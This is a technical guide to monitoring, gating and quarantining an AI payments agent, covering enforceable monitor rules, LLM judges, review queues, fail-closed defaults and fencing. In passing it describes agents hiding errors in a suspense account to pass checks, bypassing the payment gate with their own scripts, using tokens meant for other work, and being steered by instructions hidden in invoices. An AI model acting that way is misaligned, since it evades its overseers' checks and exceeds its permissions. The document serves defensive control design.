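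A payments version could require the agent to open the invoice and the purchase order before paying. This check would catch an agent that skipped a document but not one that misread it. The agent in the $42,000 example did open the invoice. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their system.

### What a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists have worked out which rules a monitor can enforce when all it can do is watch a program and intervene. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed monitors that see each step before it happens and can only halt the program. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Let P be the set of acceptable sequences of actions. P is a safety property if, for every sequence σ,

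σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ P

σ[..i] means the first i steps of σ. In words, every unacceptable sequence goes wrong at a specific step, and no later step can put it right. The £10,000 daily limit is a rule of this kind, because no later action changes the fact that the agent paid out too much.

Schneider describes such monitors as security automata. An automaton has a set of states and a list of permitted moves between them, and it halts the program when the next action has no permitted move. For the daily limit, the state is the total paid so far that day. A payment of £3,000 can move the total from £6,000 to £9,000. A second £3,000 payment would move it to £12,000, which is not permitted, so the automaton halts the program.

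A monitor can never detect a violation of the rule "The agent must eventually post every payment to the ledger", because the agent could still post the entry however long it has waited. The rule is therefore not a safety property. Replacing "eventually" with "within ten actions" makes the rule enforceable, because the monitor can halt the agent before the eleventh action. The monitor can't enforce "within ten minutes" this way, because time keeps passing after the agent halts. For the same reason, no gate can guarantee that suppliers get their money by the due date.

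*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) showed that monitors can enforce more rules if they can do more than halt a program. Its edit automata can also suppress an action, so that it has no outside effect, and insert actions of their own. The responses available to the payments company correspond to these two models, halting and editing.

| Response | Kind of automaton | What it does | Example |
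|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Security automaton | Stops the program before a forbidden step | The agent makes no more payments |
| Hold | Edit automaton | Suppresses an action and may insert the same one later | The $42,000 payment waits for a clerk |
| Correct | Edit automaton | Suppresses an action and inserts a different one | The clerk's $4,200 payment goes out instead |

Holding an action lets a monitor enforce rules about complete transactions. Suppose every payment must have a matching ledger entry, and the agent proposes the payment first. A monitor that can only halt the agent must either let the payment through, though the entry may never follow, or stop an agent that may have been about to post the entry. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the agent proposes the entry, then release both.

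This works only if the agent can carry on while its action waits. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to have sent an email and then wait to see how the agent handles the reply, because there will be no reply. Similarly, if the ledger entry has to include the bank's reference number for the payment, the agent can't prepare the entry while the payment is on hold. A delay can also change what an action does. For example, a held payment in a foreign currency may go out at a different exchange rate.

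Ligatti and colleagues call a monitor sound if everything it outputs obeys the rule, so a missed error is a failure of soundness. They call it transparent if it leaves acceptable sequences unchanged, which a false stop violates. Soundness alone is not enough, because a gate can achieve it by refusing every payment.

Under their definition, when the agent breaks a rule, the monitor may replace its actions with any acceptable sequence, including an empty one. Replacing $42,000 with either $4,200 or $1 would satisfy a $10,000 limit. The automaton therefore can't determine what the company owes, and the corrected amount has to come from the invoice or a person.

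The proofs also assume that a program can always determine whether a finite sequence of actions obeys the rule. This is true of a spending limit but not of "every expense goes in the right account", which depends on what the company bought and why.

### Asking a model whether an entry makes sense

The delivery charges that the agent recorded as furniture passed every payment check. A rule that flags accounts the company has never used for a supplier would also have missed them, because most of that supplier's bills are for furniture. Catching the error requires recognizing that "delivery to second floor" describes a service.

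A language model can check whether the chosen account fits, given the invoice line, the list of accounts and some earlier entries. It will catch some errors that fixed rules can't, but it may share the agent's weaknesses. If both use the same model to read the same blurred scan, they may make the same mistake. An attacker who hides instructions in an invoice can also influence both.

Kamath and colleagues tested such a judge. They gave the airline's or shop's full policy to DynaGuard-8B, a small language model trained to check text against written rules, and had it reject any tool call it classified as a violation. The table shows the results for agents running Qwen3-32B.

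| | Broke a rule, no guard | Broke a rule, DynaGuard | Completed, no guard | Completed, DynaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail tasks | 62.3% | 22.9% | 25.5% | 9.6% |
| Airline tasks | 64.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% | 17.0% |

These figures describe whole tasks, so they allow only a rough estimate of the miss rate and false-alarm rate for individual verdicts. If the agent would otherwise have behaved the same way, DynaGuard failed to prevent a violation in 37% of the retail tasks and 47% of the airline tasks that would have had one.

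The drop in completed retail tasks suggests that DynaGuard made many false stops. The agent completed 25.5% of the tasks unaided, and DynaGuard had nothing to stop in these because only tasks without a violation counted as completed. With DynaGuard, the agent completed only 9.6%, so DynaGuard must have blocked or disrupted the agent in at least six out of ten tasks that would have gone well. On the airline tasks, any such losses were offset by tasks that DynaGuard helped the agent complete.

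DynaGuard also gave no clear protection against hostile retail customers. The agent did what the attacker wanted in 19.6% of runs with DynaGuard and 13.7% without it, a difference of about three runs. In one case, the agent disclosed order details to a customer who hadn't proved their identity, because DynaGuard had not enforced the identity check. A fixed rule that requires the check before any disclosure handles that case easily.

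The comparison comes from researchers promoting a rival method, and DynaGuard-8B is far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so a current model might do much better. The payments company would have to test that itself on past entries for which its accountants have confirmed the correct accounts. Whatever the result, the judge should only be able to add a hold. If it could override a fixed rule, a persuasively worded invoice could get a payment past the amount limit.

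### Bookkeeping errors that still balance

In the summer of 2025, Penrose Labs, a team of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, an early test of whether models could close a company's books. Closing the books means making the internal records agree with the bank statements, what customers owe and what the company owes its suppliers. GMA CPA, an accounting firm, reports that the test used a year of data from a real software company and compared the models' work with a human accountant's. It calls the results mixed, despite some initial promise, and notes that small errors in this kind of work can compound. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* presented the result as a failure.

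Errors compound because each month starts from the balances of the one before. If the agent records a $4,200 invoice twice in January, February's opening balance overstates what the company owes suppliers by $4,200. An agent that then tries to make February's figures agree may change a correct entry.

The models of 2025 are out of date, but newer ones still make many mistakes in accounting tests. DualEntry, an accounting-software company, tests models on 101 tasks that include classifying transactions and reconciling bank accounts. *GPT-5.4 tops AI accounting test but errors remain high* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the best of 19 models in March 2026, GPT-5.4, scored 77.3%. In a later edition, *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (DualEntry, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 80.2%.

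Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes a harder test, with 160 tasks set in ten simulated companies. Scores were lower, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the experts' grading criteria on a typical attempt. Mercor emphasises how rarely any model succeeded consistently. These scores don't mean that an agent would get a fifth or half of its supplier payments wrong, because many of the tasks are much harder than paying one invoice.

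The kinds of error matter more to a monitor's design than the scores do. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* names three typical ones: a transaction in the wrong category, an entry that doesn't balance, and a reconciliation that becomes less accurate each month. A check that debits equal credits will reliably catch only the unbalanced entry. The table below applies the same check to six errors the payments agent could make.

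| Error | Does the balance check catch it? | What else could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The debit is $4,200 and the credit is $42,000 | Yes | – |
| Both are $42,000 for a $4,200 invoice | No | Matching the invoice |
| The agent posts the same invoice twice | No | A rule that allows each invoice number once |
| A delivery charge goes under furniture | No | A model or an accountant |
| A June expense goes into July | No | Comparing the delivery date with the accounting period |
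| The agent never posts a payment it made | No | Comparing the ledger with the bank statement |

The balance check is still worth having, because it takes almost no effort to run and never stops a correct entry. Fixed rules can catch most of the other errors in the table. The misplaced delivery charge is the only one that needs a judgement about meaning, and it is also one of the easiest to correct later. No check on proposed postings can catch the missing entry, since there is no posting to check.

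An agent can also satisfy the balance check without fixing the error. Accountants keep a suspense account for amounts they can't yet classify. If the ledger rejects an entry because its two sides differ by $37,800, the agent could add a line that puts $37,800 in suspense. The entry would then balance, which would hide the error. The gate should therefore hold every agent posting to a suspense account, however small the amount.

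## Setting thresholds, time limits and human review

Someone with other work to do has to review every payment the monitor holds and every suspense-account posting. The company has to decide how readily the monitor should stop a payment and what should happen when nobody responds in time.

### How many stops are right

Of the company's 2,000 daily payments, 10 are wrong. A monitor that catches 90% of the wrong payments and stops 1% of the correct ones makes 9 correct stops and about 20 false ones. Only 31% of the payments that reach the clerk are therefore wrong, even though the monitor clears 99% of correct payments. The general formula is:

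share of stops that are right = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the agent's error rate, c is the share of errors the monitor catches, and f is the false-stop rate. Most stops are false because correct payments outnumber wrong ones 199 to 1.

If the clerk spends five minutes on each stop, 29 stops take nearly two and a half hours. The table shows how this review time changes with the false-stop rate if the monitor still catches 90% of errors.

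| False-stop rate | Correct stops a day | False stops a day | Share of stops that are right | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 2 | 82% | 55 minutes |
| 1% | 9 | 20 | 31% | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 5% | 9 | 100 | 8% | 9 hours |

At 5%, even a clerk who spent eight hours a day only reviewing payments would fall about 12 payments further behind each day. After two working weeks, about 125 payments would be waiting.

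Even a 5% false-stop rate would pass the earlier cost comparison, because false stops would cost about $0.75 per payment and the gate would prevent $9.00 of loss. But that comparison assumes that the clerk recognises every error the monitor flags. If a clerk with more than 100 payments to review approves half of the wrong payments flagged, the gate prevents 45% of errors instead of 90%.

The company usually can't lower the false-stop rate without missing more errors. Suppose the monitor gives each payment a suspicion score, and raising the threshold cuts false stops to 0.1% but also cuts the catch rate to 70%. The clerk saves 100 minutes a day, but that isn't worth letting two more wrong payments go out at an average loss of $2,000 each. Giving the monitor better information is more promising. If it can compare each payment with the purchase order, it may stop fewer correct payments and miss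 fewer wrong ones.

A more accurate agent makes the clerk's job harder in one respect, because fewer of the stopped payments are wrong. If the agent makes only one error a day and the monitor stays the same, the clerk would review about 23 payments for each wrong one, and might reasonably come to expect none. The company should therefore recalculate its thresholds whenever it changes the agent's model.

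### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London tried to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million and instead entered one worth $444 billion. The controls that failed were the same kinds that a company would put around an AI agent, though no agent was involved here. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, fined the firm a total of about £62 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the most detailed timeline, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds details about the warnings.

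The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. The screen should then have multiplied the units by the index price to show the basket's value, but a data feed had failed and the software used −1 as the price. The trader saw −58,000,000, the expected figure, and continued. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of them were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. The hard blocks removed $248 billion of orders. A final window showed that the remaining basket was worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

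The trading system rejected another $7 billion and began selling the remaining $189 billion in small slices, on a schedule meant to last all day. Automatic controls suspended $163 billion of these orders as they ran. By the time the trader cancelled everything, at 09:10:30, the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares. The error cost it $48 million, and several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes.

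The hard blocks let so much through because they applied to each stock separately. The limit was $2 billion per stock, and the 349 orders averaged about $1.3 billion. The only check on the basket's total value was a soft block at $100 million. Because of the missing data, its message said that the system could not find the total. The FCA concluded that a hard block on the total would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013.

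Real-time monitoring did no better. The desk that normally watched these trades had handed monitoring over to another team at 08:48 because of staff leave. The system produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds of the first order. The covering team didn't escalate them, and was soon phoning other desks to ask why the market had fallen. A separate monitoring team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed a warning at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later.

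The trader found the error at 09:07 after noticing that the desk's risk figures pointed in the wrong direction. The bank sold an average of about $100 million of shares a minute for nearly 14 minutes. At that pace, even a team that took a minute to respond would have been too late to keep sales below the $58 million the trader intended.

### Choosing a block, a hold or a warning

Citigroup's order system could block an order or warn the trader, but the payments company can also hold a payment for someone else to review.

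| Control | Who can let the payment through | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block | Nobody, unless an authorised person changes the limit | The payment is larger than any the company would legitimately make |
| Hold | A clerk who did not propose the payment | The payment is unusual but could be correct |
| Warning | Whoever proposed the payment | The action could safely go ahead without a check |

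A warning is the weakest of these because the person or program that made the mistake also decides whether to ignore the warning. If the gate only warns the payments agent that $42,000 is high, the agent can reread its wrong figure and confirm it. Warnings can help the agent correct itself, but the gate shouldn't depend on them for any action that needs a verdict.

Hard blocks have to cover totals as well as single items. Citigroup's limit of $2 billion per stock did not cap the total across stocks. Similarly, an agent can stay under a limit on single payments by splitting a bill. The payments company could set a hard block on daily totals at, for example, twice its busiest day's total.

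A hard block set that high can only prevent disasters. Eleven days after the error, Citigroup added a hard block of $4 billion on the total value of a basket, almost 70 times what the trader had meant to sell. A mistaken basket of $3 billion would still have passed that check, though it might have failed another, because the bank also cut the limit per stock to $250 million. At the payments company, holds should cover payments that are larger than normal but below the hard block. A gate that holds any payment above five times the supplier's usual bill will catch the $42,000 payment, which is far too small to reach the daily limit.

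Limits also go out of date. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. The bank loosened the trigger from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and didn't review it until after the 2022 error. The FCA found that the old setting would have suspended more of the orders. When the payments company raises a limit for a busy season, it should set an expiry date, so the old limit returns unless someone renews the new one.

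### How long each kind of write can wait

Card payments allow the least time. *Issuing real-time authorizations* explains how a business that issues cards through the payment company Stripe can approve or decline each purchase itself. Stripe sends the request to the business's server and waits two seconds for an answer. Among other card services, Weavr allows 1.5 seconds (*Authorization forwarding*) and Increase allows four (*Real-time decisions*).

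Instant bank transfers allow slightly longer, but the banks use most of that time. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), an instant transfer in euros must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order. If the payer's bank gets no confirmation in that time, it must restore the payer's account to its earlier state. For a package of payments, the ten seconds for each payment start when the bank separates it from the package.

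The ten-second limit doesn't apply to the payments company's own checks, because it starts only when the bank receives the order. The company can hold a payment for a day and then send it as an instant transfer. But once the company sends the order, it has almost no chance of cancelling it.

The European Union's rules also give the company two checks at the bank. The company can ask its bank to limit the size of each instant payment or their daily total, and the bank must refuse anything above the limit. This works as a hard block outside the company's own software, but customers can change the limit at any time, so the agent's login must not have permission to change it. The bank must also compare the recipient's name with the account number before the payer authorises a transfer. Businesses that send payments in packages may opt out, but a company with a payments agent shouldn't, because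 the comparison can catch a payment to the wrong account.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve's FedNow service settles payments between banks in real time at any hour, according to the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026). The Federal Reserve Banks' *Operating Circular No. 8* (2024) includes a response called "Accept Without Posting", which lets the receiving bank accept a payment before crediting its customer. The supplier's bank controls this kind of hold, so the payments company can't count on it for extra time to find its own mistakes.

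A batch ledger run allows much more time for review. If the company collects the day's entries and posts them at 6 p.m., an entry proposed at noon can wait six hours for a decision. A doubtful entry can wait for the next day's run without delaying the others. Supplier payments can often wait even longer, because many invoices aren't due for weeks. The company should therefore base the review deadline on the payment's due date rather than the speed of the payment system, and hold a doubtful payment until shortly before that date if necessary.

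### A latency budget for one card purchase

Suppose the payments agent also has a Stripe-issued company card for small purchases. The company needs a latency budget that divides the two seconds among the steps that must finish before it answers. The times below are illustrative and assume the steps run slower than average.

| Step | Time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the answer travel between Stripe and the company | 300 ms | 300 ms |
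| Fixed rules check the amount, the currency and the seller | 25 ms | 325 ms |
| The monitor looks up the approved purchase request | 150 ms | 475 ms |
| A small model scores how unusual the purchase is | 600 ms | 1,075 ms |
| The database reserves part of the daily allowance | 75 ms | 1,150 ms |
| Spare time for unexpected delays | 850 ms | 2,000 ms |

A large language model that takes five seconds to read a receipt is too slow for the time limit, and so is a clerk who needs five minutes. Both could easily finish before a supplier payment or a batch ledger run.

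Average check times would be misleading. If the checks take half a second on average but exceed a two-second limit for 1% of purchases, those purchases get no answer in time. If the company declines them by default, the timeouts have the same effect as a 1% false-stop rate. The time budget also has to include every step that the deadline covers. Increase, for example, gives the company four seconds to fetch the details, decide and submit its decision, and doesn't resend a failed notification.

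The company reserves the money last, so a purchase that fails an earlier check never ties up the allowance. A late answer can still leave the records inconsistent, because the company may have reserved money for a purchase that Stripe has already declined. The company should wait for Stripe to report the final result before treating the allowance as spent.

Slow checks can still protect fast payments if companies run them beforehand. Banks used to screen both parties to each instant euro transfer against lists of people whose assets the European Union has frozen. According to the European Union's regulation, most of the transfers they flagged were harmless, but banks couldn't verify this within the time limit and had to reject the transfers. The regulation now requires banks to check their customers against these lists at least once a day, and ends the screening of individual transfers.

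The payments company can do the same by having a clerk approve a purchase in the morning, with a named seller and a maximum price. The two-second check then only has to confirm that the purchase matches the approval. If the agent tries to buy something else, the company can decline the purchase and ask a person. Stripe is testing a feature that lets a business decline a suspicious purchase and text the cardholder, who can then try again. For an agent's card, the text has to go to a phone whose messages the agent can't read.

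### When the monitor gives no answer

A monitor will sometimes crash, lose its connection or run out of time. A fail-closed gate then blocks the action, while a fail-open gate lets it through.

Card services differ in their defaults. Checkout.com's *Relay authorization requests* describes a service that declines a purchase if the business doesn't answer in time. Stripe lets each business choose what happens in that case. But if a business has never set up its own check, Stripe approves the purchase without asking it, according to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*. A company that forgot to set one up could mistake the steady approvals for a sign that its monitor was working.

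Suppose the payments company's monitor fails for an hour, during which the agent proposes 250 payments. If the gate fails open, all 250 go out, including one or two wrong ones. This adds an average loss of about $9 per payment, or $2,250 for the hour. If the gate fails closed, all 250 wait. For invoices due next week, an hour's delay costs almost nothing, so failing closed is better. Failing open would make sense only if the delay cost more than about $9 per payment.

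That calculation assumes failures are accidental. An attacker who knows the gate fails open has a reason to overload the monitor and then submit a fraudulent payment, so errors during an outage could cost much more than usual.

Redpanda's product for controlling agents fails closed. Its *Manage Access Policies* documentation describes rules that either permit or forbid an action. The gate refuses a request unless a rule permits it, and a matching prohibition overrides any number of permissions. The gate also refuses the request if an error occurs while it evaluates a prohibition.

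A rule that produces an error can block far more than the company intended. Suppose a rule forbids people from viewing any agent whose "confidential" tag is set to "true". If the rule reads the tag without first checking that it exists, it produces an error for every untagged agent. The gate then refuses access to all of those agents, even though the rule was meant to restrict only confidential ones. Redpanda's software rejects a new rule with this mistake, but it doesn't recheck stored rules when the definitions they depend on change. A company that uses it should therefore resubmit its old rules after such a change.

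Redpanda writes these rules in Cedar, a policy language with the opposite default. According to its documentation, Cedar's engine skips any rule that produces an error. The designers considered refusing the request instead, but worried that an application with 100 working rules might suddenly refuse every request because of a faulty 101st.

Cedar can safely skip a faulty permission, because the request only loses one possible reason for approval, but skipping a faulty prohibition may allow the action it was meant to stop. Redpanda's choice is better for payments because a fault that stops all payments gets attention within minutes, whereas a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until someone finds the loss. Cedar reports which rules failed, so a company that uses it directly can add the stricter behaviour itself.

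Citigroup's soft block on the basket's total in effect failed open, because it couldn't calculate the total and the trader could dismiss its message along with hundreds of others. The payments gate should hold a payment when a price, purchase order or exchange rate is missing.

A product that fails closed can still let some content through. Redpanda's *How Guardrails Work* (2026) describes a gateway that filters text going to and from a language model and rejects a request if it can't complete an evaluation. However, one type of filter reports what it finds without blocking it, and when a response arrives in batches, the gateway can't take back those it has already delivered.

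The company doesn't have to choose one policy for every action.

| Action | If the monitor doesn't answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a supplier | Hold the payment until the monitor returns | A short delay is cheap, and the money may be unrecoverable |
| Buying with a card | Use a few simple rules | The seller needs an answer now |
| Moving an expense between internal accounts | Let it through and mark it as unchecked | An accountant can reverse it later |
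| Posting an entry that triggers a payment | Hold the entry | Another program may send money within seconds |

The simple rules for card purchases could allow up to $100 at a known seller and a total of $1,000 for the whole outage, which would limit the company's loss however many purchases the agent attempted. Stripe's Autopilot similarly applies preset rules when a business's server fails. Stripe warns businesses not to treat approved purchases as evidence that their own check is working, because Autopilot may be approving them. The recorded reason for each decision shows whether it followed a timeout or an error, and the payments company should raise an alarm when such decisions become frequent.

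### What a reviewer needs to see

An approval request that says only "Pay $42,000 to the furniture supplier?" leaves the clerk with little to go on. The problem that Chen and colleagues describe for automated checks, that a single tool call rarely shows enough to judge a task, applies to human approval too. For the furniture payment, the clerk should see:

- the original invoice, next to the amount the agent proposes to pay
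- the purchase order and the supplier's last few payments
- any recent change to the supplier's bank details
- the reason the monitor stopped the payment
- anything else that will happen on approval, such as an email to the supplier

The clerk should see the agent's explanation only after this evidence, if at all, because an agent that misread the invoice will still give a sensible-sounding reason for paying $42,000.

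A reviewer may miss an error even when the warning shows an accurate figure. In the last window before the orders went out, Citigroup's trader saw the true size of the remaining basket, about $196 billion. That was roughly 3,400 times the intended amount, but the window showed only the figure and a request for confirmation. A message such as "This payment is ten times the supplier's usual bill" makes the comparison for the reader.

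The screen's design also encouraged traders to dismiss warnings out of habit. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that traders could easily click through them. Adding a second person doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since the official who checked Citigroup's $81 trillion entry in 2024 also missed the extra zeros. These are single cases involving bank employees, so they don't show how often people approve an AI agent's actions without reading them.

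The payments company can look for signs of this in its own records. If about nine of the 29 payments held each day are wrong, a clerk who reads them carefully should reject or correct about nine. A clerk who approves all but one or two a day for a week may be approving out of habit, although the agent may also have improved or the monitor may have started to miss errors. A colleague can find out which by reviewing a sample of the approved payments. The system should also record whether the clerk opened the invoice and for how long, because a clerk who approves a payment after three seconds can't have read the invoice.

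Some approvals should require a little work. For large payments, the clerk could type the amount from the original invoice before seeing the agent's figure, and the gate could compare the two. This would catch the $42,000 error even if the clerk was on the thirtieth payment of the day. Typing the amount for every payment would be a nuisance, so the company should reserve this check for payments that could do serious harm.

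### Keeping the queue short enough to read

The company can start from the clerk's time and work back to the threshold. If a clerk can give the queue two hours of careful attention a day, that allows 24 reviews at five minutes each. The highest false-stop rate the company can afford is then:

(24 reviews − 9 correct stops) / 1,990 correct payments = 0.75%

The original 1% is therefore slightly too high for this clerk. The company could add half an hour of review time or improve the rule that causes the most false stops. Raising the threshold for every rule would be simpler, but it would weaken the rules that work well.

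Grouping related holds saves more time than speeding up each review. Most of Citigroup's 711 warnings came from one wrong number, and a single warning about the size of the basket would have been far more useful. If the payments agent misreads the same invoice template 12 times, the clerk should see one item with 12 payments attached. But the clerk shouldn't be able to approve unrelated payments with one click, the way the trader dismissed the warnings.

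The order in which staff review alerts matters too. In May 2018, a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the day's closing price, so that the two trades would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the monitoring desk saw the rejected purchase first, split it into smaller orders and bought 2 million shares. It didn't see the rejected sale until the market had closed, and the bank lost $2.7 million. The monitoring software hadn't linked the two orders or ranked its alerts by value, so the staff worked through them in sequence.

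The payments company should rank holds by the money at risk and how soon each payment is due. It should also link a held payment to any related ones, such as a refund from the same supplier. Each hold needs a deadline, because small payments could otherwise wait indefinitely behind large ones. When the deadline passes, the hold should go to a second reviewer or expire without payment, but never turn into an automatic approval.

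Someone also has to be responsible for the queue when the usual clerk is away. Citigroup's monitoring desk arranged cover, but the covering team normally monitored clients' trades, not suspended orders from the bank's own desks. A substitute for the payments clerk should practise on real holds beforehand.

If holds rise suddenly, the company should stop the agent before reviewing the held payments. If the queue normally receives 29 payments a day and has 60 by ten in the morning, the agent or the monitor has probably developed a fault that affects many payments at once. Working through them one by one would use up the clerk's attention while the agent kept adding more.

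## Quarantining the agent and dealing with work in progress

With 60 payments on hold by ten in the morning, the payments company decides to stop its agent. It could end the batch the agent is working on, shut the agent out completely, or shut out every agent that uses the same model. Whichever it chooses, some payments will already be partway to the bank, and someone has to find each one and decide what to do with it.

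### Four sizes of stop

A run is one job from start to finish, such as processing a batch of 100 invoices. It includes the work of any sub-agents (helper agents) that the agent starts for that job.

| What the company stops | Evidence that justifies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One action | This action looks wrong, and nothing suggests that the next one will be | A $42,000 payment for a $4,200 invoice |
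| One run | Several actions in the same job share a fault | The agent misreads every invoice in a batch that uses one template |
| One agent | The fault appears in separate runs, or the agent bypasses the gate | The agent writes a script that calls the payment service directly |
| All agents sharing a model or credential | The cause lies in something they share | A password leaks, or two unrelated agents start failing after a model update |

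MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, offers a similar range in its kill switch. A customer can stop a single request, a session, one copy of an agent or, in an emergency, a whole tenant (everything in that customer's area). MuleSoft argues for small stops on the grounds that one faulty agent shouldn't take down twelve that are working correctly. That is right if the customer knows where the fault is. Otherwise, the customer should stop the larger group and then restart the parts that prove healthy.

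Counting holds helps only if the company knows how many are normal. Its monitor holds about 29 of the 2,000 daily payments, so if the agent works in 20 batches of 100, each batch has an average of 1.4 holds. If holds are independent, a batch will have five or more by chance about once every three working days, and eight or more less than once a year. The company could therefore alert someone at five holds and end the run automatically at eight. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, similarly recommends measuring each agent's normal behaviour and automating containment when an anomaly is severe enough.

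Some events justify stopping the agent the first time they happen. If the agent logs in with an employee's password, the company should block its access immediately and change the password.

The company can stop one agent or run without stopping others only if it can tell them apart. *Kill Switches for Autonomous AI Agents*, a guide on a personal website, points out that a platform that recognises only users or services can't end one particular run. Similarly, if five agents share a password, revoking it stops all five.

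### Why ending the process is not enough

Suppose an engineer ends the agent's program after the payment service has accepted 12 instructions from it. The service will send them to the bank anyway, because it doesn't check whether the program that submitted them is still running. A payment scheduled for next Friday will still go out that day. Any script the agent started on another machine will keep running, and the agent's sub-agents may too.

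On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on part of this problem, after several incidents in which AI agents did things nobody had authorised. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice is interim and formal guidance will replace it.

Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the agency wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. The agency warns that this may take more than stopping the AI process, and recommends controls that quickly restrict network access and cut the connection between the agent and its model. The agent can't choose new actions without the model, and its leftover scripts can't reach the payment service without the network.

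Neither measure recalls an instruction that the payment service has already accepted. Cutting the network can also leave a job half done. If the agent itself instructed the bank and then posted to the ledger, losing its connection between those steps would leave a payment with no matching entry. The payments company avoids this by giving both steps to a separate posting program, which stays connected when the agent is cut off.

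### The quarantine procedure

The company should prepare the following steps in advance, in this order:

1. Refuse new writes from the agent and its sub-agents at the gate.
2. Revoke every credential the agent holds or could have found.
3. Raise the agent's generation number, so that late writes from before the quarantine fail.
4. Freeze its pending entries, so that nobody can post one without examining it again.
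5. Stop its sub-agents, scripts and scheduled jobs.
6. List everything that has committed since the fault began.
7. Compensate for the committed actions that were wrong.
8. Release the agent or retire it.

Refusing writes at the gate comes first because it is a single change that takes effect quickly, whereas the agent's credentials may be spread over several services. A program can carry out the first five steps in seconds, but the other three need people and may take days. Those three have to wait until the agent can no longer write. Otherwise the list would go out of date while someone compiled it, and the agent might repeat an error that an accountant had just reversed.

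Before ending any process, the company should save the agent's session and notes outside the agent's reach. Without them, the company may never find out why the agent went wrong.

### Revoking credentials

The NCSC counts API keys, authenticated sessions and permissions to act on a user's behalf as part of an agent's "blast radius", the damage it could do if it failed. The company should therefore revoke these as well as the login it gave the agent. PocketOS's agent used a token meant for other work, so revoking only the agent's own credentials wouldn't have stopped it.

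Revocation may also take time. Many services accept an access token until it expires, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. An agent that makes 20 writes a second could make another 6,000 with a token that lasts five more minutes. The NCSC recommends giving credentials the shortest practical lifetime, which limits these extra writes but doesn't prevent them.

According to Turner, the agency also suggests that a proxy, a program between the agent and other services, could add the credential to each request so the agent never has it. The company could then cut the agent off at the proxy without waiting for a token to expire.

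### Rejecting late writes

A write that the agent sent before the quarantine can still reach the system of record afterward. With an event stream, the broker checks the agent's credentials when the agent writes a message, not when another program reads it. A payment that entered the stream at 9:59 has already passed that check, so revoking the credentials at 10:00 doesn't stop it.

A generation number solves this. Each time the company quarantines an agent, it raises the agent's number by one. Every proposal carries the number that was current when the agent sent it, and the posting program applies this rule:

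accept write w from agent a only if g(w) = G(a)

Here g(w) is the generation number on the write and G(a) is the agent's current generation number. Suppose the company quarantines the agent in generation 7 and brings it back the next day as generation 8. If a delayed payment from generation 7 arrives that afternoon, the posting program rejects it, even though the agent is now allowed to make payments.

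The posting program should check this number, like the version number on a supplier's record, in the ledger transaction that posts the payment.

Engineers call this technique fencing. Kafka uses it for programs that write in transactions. Each program has a fixed transactional ID, and Kafka raises a number called the epoch each time a copy of the program starts and registers under that ID. If an older copy that seemed to have crashed starts writing again, Kafka refuses its writes because its epoch is out of date.

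Kafka's fencing blocks older copies of a program in favor of the newest, which is unsafe when the newest copy is a faulty agent. If the agent restarted and registered again, it would get the highest epoch and could fence off its own replacement. The company therefore needs a separate generation number that only the quarantine program can raise. The gateway should stamp this number on each proposal, because an agent that supplied the number itself could falsely claim to be in the current generation.

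### Payments caught halfway

The right treatment for each payment depends on how far it had got when the quarantine began.

| Where the payment is | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Proposed, with no verdict | Keep it pending, and have a clerk check it against the original invoice |
| Approved but not posted | Reject the old approval and have a clerk examine it again |
| Posted to the ledger but not sent | Pause the instruction, then send it if it is correct or cancel it and reverse the entry |
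| Sent to the bank, with no reply | Ask the bank what happened before doing anything else |
| Settled and correct | Leave it alone |
| Settled and wrong | Ask for the money back and correct the ledger |

Approved payments need a second review because the evidence has changed. A clerk who approved an unusual payment at 9:30 didn't know that the agent was misreading a whole template.

Some frozen payments will fall due during the quarantine. If a clerk pays one through the bank's website and the company later releases the pending entry, the supplier will get the money twice. The clerk should either cancel the pending entry first or pay through the usual payment service with the pending entry's idempotency key.

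The list of committed actions has to go back to the start of the fault, which may be days before anyone noticed it. If the supplier changed its invoice template on Monday and the quarantine began on Thursday, someone has to check Monday's payments too. The list should draw on the bank statement as well as the gate's records.

Reversing everything on the list would be a mistake. Even an agent with a serious fault may have paid most suppliers correctly, and each unnecessary refund request would create more work and another chance for error.

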